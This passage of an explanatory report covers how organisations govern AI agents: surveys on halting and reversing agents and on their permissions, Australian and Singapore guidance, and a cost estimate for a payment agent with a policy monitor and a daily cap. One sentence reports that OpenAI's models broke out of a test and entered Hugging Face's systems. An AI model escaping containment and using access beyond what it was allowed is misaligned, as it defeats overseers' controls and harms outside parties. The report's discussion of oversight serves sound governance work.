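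Surveys suggest that many organisations are not prepared to halt an AI agent or reverse its changes. In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports a survey of more than 800 business decision-makers whose organisations already use agents. Only 30% had a robust and fully tested way to reverse an agent's changes, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover every agent or type of incident. Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, supported the survey.

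### The Illumio survey

In an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Help Net Security, 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This suggests that many organisations know broadly what their agents do but could not reconstruct a particular incident.

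The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, making it the least popular option, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Nandakumara explains that companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". An expiry date in the access record would at least force them to review the permissions.

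Illumio sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it benefits when companies worry about agents with too few limits. The 70% figure doesn't measure how much authority organisations have given AI, because one that lets AI reset passwords counts the same as one that lets it pay suppliers. Some of the other results are about intentions. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* reports that 32% let AI conduct investigations without oversight and 29% let it deploy code changes unsupervised, but the summary in Illumio's *The Newsroom* says only that organisations are prepared to allow such things.

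A survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security company, found a similar gap. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* adds that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these left working credentials behind. Cequence also sells a remedy, but the finding about credentials is plausible because people have little reason to remove them once a project has ended.

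### Low-risk tasks or proportionate controls

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They reason that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, that every connected tool gives attackers another way in, and that one faulty component can mislead the rest. They also doubt that current tests can establish whether an agent is secure, because small changes in wording can alter the results and test conditions only partly match real ones. Until methods and standards improve, they want organisations to expect that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

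This advice makes more sense as a starting point than as a strict rule, because other parts of the same guidance explain how people should approve high-impact actions. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. Those controls would have little purpose if agents never did anything risky. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), to which the Australian centre belongs, supported this reading in a July statement that recommended beginning with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature. The directorate published the statement after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software platform. It still encouraged organisations to adopt AI and expected agents to become a powerful help to cyber defenders.

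IMDA asks organisations to weigh the benefits of using agents against the risks, apply controls in proportion, and decide whether they can tolerate the risk that remains. It does not restrict agents to low-risk work. An organisation can therefore consider facts that general advice can't, such as how easily it can recover a payment. But it also has a stake in the decision, and often makes it under pressure. In Economist Enterprise's survey, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Some of the harm may also fall on outsiders who had no say, such as a supplier whose bank details leak.

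Supporters of wider use can reply that caution also holds up useful work. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore software company, says its agents cut the work of answering a security questionnaire at a Hong Kong financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. According to SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*, nearly nine in ten companies delayed AI projects over security and governance concerns, by almost six months on average. That figure comes from AvePoint, which sells data governance software. It doesn't show how many of the delays prevented harm, but it suggests that unresolved security questions can delay useful projects as well as dangerous ones.

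For the payment agent, the finance manager can estimate both the cost of human review and the losses it would prevent. The agent gets 18 of the 1,800 smaller invoices wrong each month. If the policy monitor stops three-quarters of these errors, 4.5 remain. A clerk who reviewed every small invoice would catch about four of the remaining errors, worth roughly $2,600 in total, and would need 90 hours. If her time costs more than about $29 an hour, the review costs more than the ordinary errors it prevents. The company would have to check the three-quarters figure by running the monitor alongside the clerk for a month or two.

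That estimate leaves out attacks, and the daily cap is a better guide to those losses than any average. A successful attack could take up to $60,000 in a day unless someone stopped the payments during the overnight wait. A company might reasonably sign the acting record if it could absorb this loss. Otherwise, it should lower the cap or keep the agent in drafting mode.
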